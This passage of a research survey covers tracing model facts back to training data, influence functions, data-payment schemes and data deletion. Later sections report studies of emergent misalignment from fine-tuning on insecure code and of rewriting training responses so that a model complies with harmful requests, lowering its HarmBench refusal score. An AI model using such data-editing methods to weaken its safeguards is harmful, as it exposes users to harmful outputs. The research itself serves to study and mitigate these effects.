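### Finding sentences that state a fact

The idea that influence should lead back to a statement of the fact comes from Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues' *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They proposed "fact tracing", the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular assertion. To have the right answers in advance, they fine-tuned a model on facts that were new to it and labelled the sentences that expressed each one. BM25, which does not use the model, found these sentences more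 precisely than a gradient method or a comparison of the model's hidden states.

Part of BM25's advantage came from how the sentences were worded. In a second dataset, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities and gave each one four written forms, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". They also paraphrased the relations between the entities. With these changes, the model-based methods became much more competitive.

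Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, added a test of whether the retrieved passages have any effect. They used 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion parameters, and searched either 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from a dataset called T-REx or all 365 million passages of C4, the web text on which they had trained the model. They measured two things:

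- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.
- The tail-patch score is the average change in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a retrieved passage, starting from the finished model. It covers the top ten passages for each fact.

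| Method | T-REx, reciprocal rank | T-REx, tail-patch | C4, reciprocal rank | C4, tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (a text encoder) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and the text encoder were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as theirs did. On T-REx, TrackStar's passages also had a larger effect than the sentences labeled as stating the fact. The T-REx labels contain some errors, and for C4 another language model classified which passages stated a fact, with error rates of 11–13% in a manual check. These errors are too small to explain the gaps.

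Normalising the gradients was essential. On C4, the dot product of gradients scaled only by the optimizer's statistics had a tail-patch score of +0.04%, and dividing by the gradients' lengths raised it to +1.95%. This is a little surprising, since normalised scores don't estimate the size of an effect. Chang and colleagues think normalising removes noise, especially long irrelevant passages with large gradients.

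The size of the search also affects the score. TRAK's reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it searched only the right sentences and about 300 distractors per fact, as in previous work, and 0.001 when it searched all of T-REx.

A passage can share words with a query without stating the same fact, though. One that denies a claim can contain nearly all of the claim's words, so BM25 tends to rank it highly. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) searched a collection of 10,000 pieces of evidence that included contradictory claims. BM25 had an F1 score of 0.55, while a system that used a language model to judge whether each candidate supported the claim reached 0.91. F1 combines precision with the share of correct passages found and has a maximum of 1.

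### Why stating a fact and causing its recall come apart

Training on a passage can raise the probability of the right answer even if the passage doesn't state the fact. For example, training on the word "English" makes "English" a more likely answer to any question about language. Of TrackStar's top passages in C4, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name. In the small word-prediction model of the previous section, this effect corresponds to raising $b_y$, which makes a word more likely after every word, rather than $W_{yx}$, which makes it more likely only after a particular word. The effect could also explain why so many of the influential sentences in Sindlinger and colleagues' study named only one entity.

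Other passages supply a step in an inference. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage reported that he was born in Amsterdam. Akyürek and colleagues had anticipated such cases, noting that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a text that mentions only Honolulu. If only passages that state the fact were labeled correct, retrieving either of these would count as an error.

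A passage can also state the fact but have almost no effect because the model already knows it. In a language model's last layer, the derivative of the log-probability of the correct token $y$ with respect to that token's score is $1-p_y$. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.2, the derivative is 0.8, but at a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01. Normalising the passage's gradient doesn't solve this, because the words the model already predicts still contribute little compared with the other words in the passage. The gradient of a text that says Munich is in Germany may therefore come mostly from its other content. Chang and colleagues suggest that this "saturation" is one reason why TrackStar found fewer passages stating the fact when the fact was very common. TrackStar did best on facts whose entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, where close to 40% of the top passages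 stated the fact.

Some of the gap is error in the method. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics. Another high-ranking passage repeated a notice about the languages a web page was available in. Gradients add up over a passage, so many weakly relevant repetitions can outweigh one clear statement.

The tail-patch score measures what a passage would add to the finished model, so a passage that taught the fact early in training may now have almost no effect. The score also resembles what a gradient method estimates, which gives TrackStar an advantage over BM25. The result shows that TrackStar is better at finding passages that would strengthen the model's present answer, but determining which passages the model originally learned the fact from would require retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues cite retraining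 experiments with mixed results. In work by Nadkarni and colleagues, removing mentions of the entities suppressed the learning of facts, but sentences naming both entities didn't fully explain what the models had learned.

The gap may narrow in better models. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that influential passages stated the fact more often as the models grew and as training went on, but the gap was still large at 8 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite results by Ruis and colleagues for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

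### Evidence about rewording

None of these studies compares a training sentence's influence before and after rewording, so their evidence on invariance is indirect. The clearest evidence concerns the passive, which is also one of Liu and Penn's rewordings. In Dai and colleagues' corpus, passives with the benchmark's verbs make up 4.3% of the sentences, but 29% of the 100 most influential ones for queries about the passive. Removing 60,000 of these passives lowered accuracy on those queries by 2.6 points more than removing random sentences did. Rewriting them in the active voice would presumably remove much of the same evidence. An accurate influence score for a query about grammar should therefore change when a sentence is rewritten from passive to active, even if its meaning stays the same. Liu and Penn's invariance could hold only for queries about content, such as the names they used.

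Sindlinger and colleagues also checked whether the influential sentences with a property contained the same expression as the query or a different one of the same kind, such as "ever" instead of "anymore". A different expression appeared in about 30% of these sentences for words that need a negative context, 11% for "there" with a quantifier, and under 3% on average for reflexives and questions. This suggests that influence depends on particular words. However, the ranking method contributes to this result, because subtracting the score for "herself" from the score for "himself" ranks sentences with "himself" specifically higher.

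For facts, Akyürek and colleagues' invented entities come closest to a test of rewording, since the same fact appears under different names and phrasings. But a method can score well on retrieval without giving these versions equal influence, because mean reciprocal rank counts only the first correct passage. A method that ranked one version of a fact first and its paraphrase millionth could still get a perfect score.

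Chen and colleagues report that BM25 can get much worse when someone rephrases the text slightly, as expected for a score based on shared words. They didn't run this test on gradient similarity. They also left it out of their experiment with contradictory evidence, because they consider it meaningful only when the query and the training example put the question and answer in the same form. If that is right, rewording would be a problem for influence too, but they assume this requirement without testing it.

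A small change to the retraining designs would test this directly. Researchers could paraphrase the sentences that state a fact instead of deleting them, retrain several times, and compare the change in the model's recall with the change the influence scores predict.

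## Consequences for crediting, debugging and removing training data

Training data often state the same fact many times in different words. An influence method can give all these wordings similar scores or score each one separately, and the choice affects who gets credit for the fact and which texts get fixed or deleted. Neither approach is right for every purpose, as even a model with a single parameter can show.

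### One fact in five wordings

Let $\theta$ measure how firmly a model asserts a fact, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Every statement of the fact has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ regardless of its wording, so this model treats all wordings as equivalent. A penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ pulls $\theta$ towards 0. With $k$ statements, and with losses added instead of averaged, training minimises

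$$\frac{k}{2}(\theta-1)^2+\frac12\theta^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta^*=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

At $\theta^*$, each statement's gradient is $-1/(k+1)$ and the Hessian is $k+1$. The influence function therefore estimates that removing one statement lowers $\theta$ by $1/(k+1)^2$. Removing all of them lowers $\theta$ to 0.

| Statements of the fact | Estimated drop, one removed | Sum of the estimates | True drop, all removed |
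|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With five statements, the score for each one is reasonable, since removing one lowers $\theta$ by only 0.033. But the sum of the scores, 0.14, seriously underestimates the effect of removing all five, which lowers $\theta$ by 0.83. As the number of statements grows, the model depends more on them as a group, yet their summed score shrinks. Someone reading a ranked list of scores could easily conclude that the model's best-supported facts have no source.

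### Wordings with nothing in common

If each wording instead has its own parameter, with the same loss and penalty, all five parameters settle at 0.5. For a query in the first wording, the first statement scores 0.25 and the other four score zero. If the user rewords the query, all the credit moves to a different statement.

Real models probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let the prediction for wording $i$ be $a+b_i$, where all wordings share $a$ and only wording $i$ uses $b_i$, and give each parameter the same kind of penalty. After training on five statements, every prediction is 0.857. For a query in the first wording, the matching statement scores 0.082 and each of the four paraphrases scores 0.010. Removing either the matching statement or all four paraphrases lowers the prediction for that query to 0.667, although the paraphrases' scores add up to only half of the matching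 statement's score.

### Scoring a group of examples

In larger experiments, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) also found that the summed influence of a group's members mostly underestimated the effect of removing the group. It tested 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, with each group containing from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's influence can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences.

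One remedy is a Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian without the group before estimating how the parameters shift. In the one-parameter example, this gives the exact answer, 0.83, because the loss is quadratic. But every new group needs a new matrix inverse. *Rescaled Influence Functions* avoids this by taking a Newton step for each example separately and adding the results. In logistic regressions on images, text and sound, these sums predicted the effect of removing up to 5% of the data much better than ordinary influence.

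Paraphrases are a hard case for that method. For the five statements, the rescaled sum is 0.17, hardly better than 0.14. The accuracy proof assumes that different examples affect mostly different directions of the parameters, but statements of the same fact affect mostly the same ones. With the example's numbers, the theorem covers the removal of at most two statements.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples. Write $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta^*)$ for the estimated shift due to example $i$, $u_S$ for the sum of these shifts over a group $S$, and $H_f$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the measured output $f$. With an averaged training loss, the estimated effect of removing the group is

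$$\frac1N\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S .$$

The second term is a sum of products $u_i^\top H_f u_j$, which are large and positive when two examples change the output in similar ways. Adding data flips the sign of the first term but not the second, so near-duplicates lower each other's estimated value. In tests on groups of similar examples, this estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining for all six combinations of dataset and model, exceeding ordinary influence by up to 0.67.

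The correction doesn't fix the five-statement example. If the output is $\theta$ itself, $H_f$ is zero and the correction changes nothing. If the output is the loss on the fact, the estimated increase goes from 0.023 to 0.033, but the true increase is 0.486. Most of the error comes from the first-order estimate of the parameter shift, which the corrected formula still uses. Removing five sentences from a large training set barely changes the Hessian as a whole, but could change it a lot in a direction that only those sentences affect.

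Redundancy matters when developers choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and tested the result on seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Penalising overlap between the chosen examples raised the average to 66.9. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, methods that chose texts by similarity alone did better than either influence method.

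Sun and colleagues trained an encoder on retraining results. When it scores a group of examples, it gives more weight to those whose similarity to the query is strongly positive or negative, and the weights add up to 1. This weighting raised the encoder's average linear datamodelling score by about a third. Because the weights have a fixed total, a group of five identical statements gets the same score as one statement. Copies therefore can't inflate a score, but in the one-parameter model the extra statements do raise $\theta$, from 0.5 to 0.83.

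### Paying rights holders

Suppose providers A and B each supply one statement of the same fact, and the model treats wordings as equivalent. Each statement has an influence score of 0.111. If A adds four paraphrases of its own, every statement's score falls to 0.020. A's total drops from 0.111 to 0.102, while B's falls by more than four fifths. A scheme that pays a fixed price per unit of influence gives A no reason to add paraphrases, but B still loses money if A does. If the scheme instead divides a fixed sum in proportion to influence, A's share rises from a half to five sixths.

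Making the score sensitive to wording doesn't prevent this kind of padding. If credit for each query goes mostly to the statement that matches its wording, a provider can earn more by publishing many versions to match more queries.

Instead of influence functions, most research on fair payment for data uses the Shapley value, which averages what a provider's data add to the model over all the orders in which providers could join. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that providers can also manipulate it. Suppose two providers' data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each provider receives a half. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all three parts, each account receives a third, so that provider gets two thirds.

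One remedy is to group near-identical examples, value each group as one unit, and divide its payment among the providers. In a test on synthetic data, a provider who submitted near-duplicates under several names received 1.74 times its honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value. With grouping, it received 0.96 times its honest payment. Grouping did not help when a provider split distinct examples between accounts, because there were no near-duplicates to detect.

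Grouping can also make matters worse. When 40% of the links between unrelated examples were false merges and each account in a group received an equal share, the manipulating provider got 2.46 times its honest payment. For news text, a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90 on the cosine between embeddings worked, but stricter thresholds missed the copies. Burnat and Davidson made their near-duplicates by adding noise to feature vectors, so they did not test real paraphrases. Liu and Penn's sBERT cosines come from a different encoder, but their medians for passives and topicalized sentences fall on either side of 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 might therefore group some paraphrases with the original and leave out others.

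Grouping also doesn't show who produced the data first. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) finds that someone who only copies a dataset can take value from its creators under the ordinary Shapley value. Its alternative credits the creators for the original data and the copier only for any further improvement. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) keeps a group's value the same when other participants regroup, but describes the copying of another group's valuable data as a problem that is still open in general.

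Whether a paraphrase should earn the same as the original depends on what the payment is for. If the payment is for information, the two should earn the same, at least if both authors found the information themselves. But copyright generally protects the way a text expresses a fact, not the fact itself. If a model reproduces one author's distinctive phrasing, payments based on a score that spreads credit over everyone who reported the same fact would underpay that author.

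### Finding the source of a fault

A developer who traces a wrong answer usually wants to find the training examples behind the underlying error, and rewording the question shouldn't change which examples turn up. Averaging the influence scores over many rewordings reduces this dependence on wording. Because the score is linear in the query's gradient, using the average gradient as the query gives the same result with one search of the training data instead of many.

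Averaging influence scores across wordings is a mistake if the fault appears in only one of them. A model may state a fact correctly in one order and fail in the other, or misbehave only after a particular phrase. To explain the difference, the developer should subtract the scores for the wording that works from those for the wording that fails.

A method for correcting training data should find every version of a false claim, because correcting only one of five leaves the model almost as confident as before. Sensitivity to the differences between versions is also useful, since it can show which one the model is repeating. Even for a single bad example, the size of the influence score can be misleading. *Rescaled Influence Functions* describes a classifier of cars and trucks trained with one test image added under the wrong label. Ordinary influence underestimated how much removing that image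 would change the prediction.

### Influence on an internal concept

Many faults are general tendencies, such as flattery, that no single text captures. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, found for example by comparing activations with and without the trait. If $a(x)$ is the activation on a text $x$, the score for training example $z$ is, with the sign chosen so that positive means support,

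$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

This score estimates how much giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept when the model reads $x$. The wording of $x$ still affects the gradient, so the score isn't guaranteed to be invariant, but it no longer depends on how the model predicts each word of a chosen answer.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model rate traits such as "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating in every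 setting. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on only a small, highly ranked part.

Kowal and colleagues report in their main text that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on all the datasets and traits, though their abstract claims only comparable performance. They also grouped the training examples by features that a separate model had learned to recognise. For a query about revenge that also mentioned privacy and identity checks, ordinary influence gave high scores to features such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave them to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They add that Concept Influence's top feature scored nearly 2,000 times higher, but this comparison means little because one method measures an activation and the other a loss.

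Concept Influence takes as long as ordinary influence, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the inverse Hessian. Vector Filter ignores curvature and simplifies further, taking only the dot product of $v$ with the training text's activation, and needs 57 seconds. In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an "evil" rating of 0.8, the best result of any method.

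A plain comparison of representations can therefore beat influence at a practical task, but it was less reliable when the training data looked unlike the fault. On mathematics answers with deliberate mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, while the gradient methods did better. None of these experiments involved rewording the test text or the training examples, so whether a concept score is more stable under paraphrase remains untested.

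### Rewriting influential examples

An influence score predicts what happens when an example's weight changes, but a developer can also change what the example teaches. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two on abstention, the habit of declining to answer when a question has no reliable answer. They measured influence on the average log-probability of the right response to 300 such questions. They then took the fine-tuning examples with the most positive or the most negative influence, 2.5% of the data, and retrained four language models after one of three changes:

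- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight;
- keeping each instruction but replacing the response with one that abstains, or with one that answers.

Deletion and doubling had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting had much larger effects. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions each model abstained on after the responses were changed to abstentions.

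| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most positive rewritten | Most negative rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

The comparison with random examples matters most, because adding abstentions anywhere could make a model abstain more. Using influence to choose where to add them evidently worked better than choosing at random. The models also declined some questions they should have answered, so precision fell, but overall accuracy stayed close to its original level.

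The advantage was less consistent when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusing harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. Teaching the model to comply lowered its score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.841 to 0.416 with the most positive examples and to 0.631 with random ones. On another set, the two choices gave nearly equal scores of 0.334 and 0.346. Teaching the model to refuse improved several safety scores but halved the score on one test for refusing harmless requests.

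These rewritings change the message, so they don't test invariance. They are still relevant to it because Luo and colleagues also scored each new response using the original model. The change in score depends on the difference between the old and new gradients, as it does for a paraphrase. Replacing responses with abstentions moved the scores in the expected direction, and the most negative scores became positive. A comparison group of paraphrased responses would show how much of the effect comes from new wording alone.

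### Deleting data

A request to delete a document differs from a request to remove a fact from a model. The natural standard for deleting a document is a model retrained without it, and that model will still contain the fact if four other texts state it. In the one-parameter example, $\theta$ should fall only from 0.83 to 0.80, so the low influence score is correct, and the fact's presence in the model doesn't mean that the deletion failed. A better check would use a query sensitive to wording to test whether the model can still reproduce the document's phrasing.

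Removing the fact requires finding every version of it. A rule that deletes only statements with an influence above 0.03 would delete none of the five, although together they are the model's only source for the fact. Deleting four of them still leaves $\theta$ at 0.5. Sensitivity to wording causes a different failure. In the mixed model with shared and separate parameters, deleting only the statement that matches the query leaves the prediction at 0.667, because the paraphrases still support it.

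It therefore makes sense to collect the statements by content before estimating influence. The tracing experiments showed that text search and text encoders are better than influence estimates at finding passages that state a fact. A Newton step or retraining can then estimate the effect of removing the whole group. Searching by content won't catch texts that teach the fact indirectly, so the retrained model needs testing with questions in several wordings and in both orders.

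Luo and colleagues found that deleting 2.5% of the data had little effect, whereas Dai and colleagues lowered grammatical accuracy by deleting about the same share of a corpus. This may be because Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models. Deleting fine-tuning examples can't remove what a model learned during pretraining.
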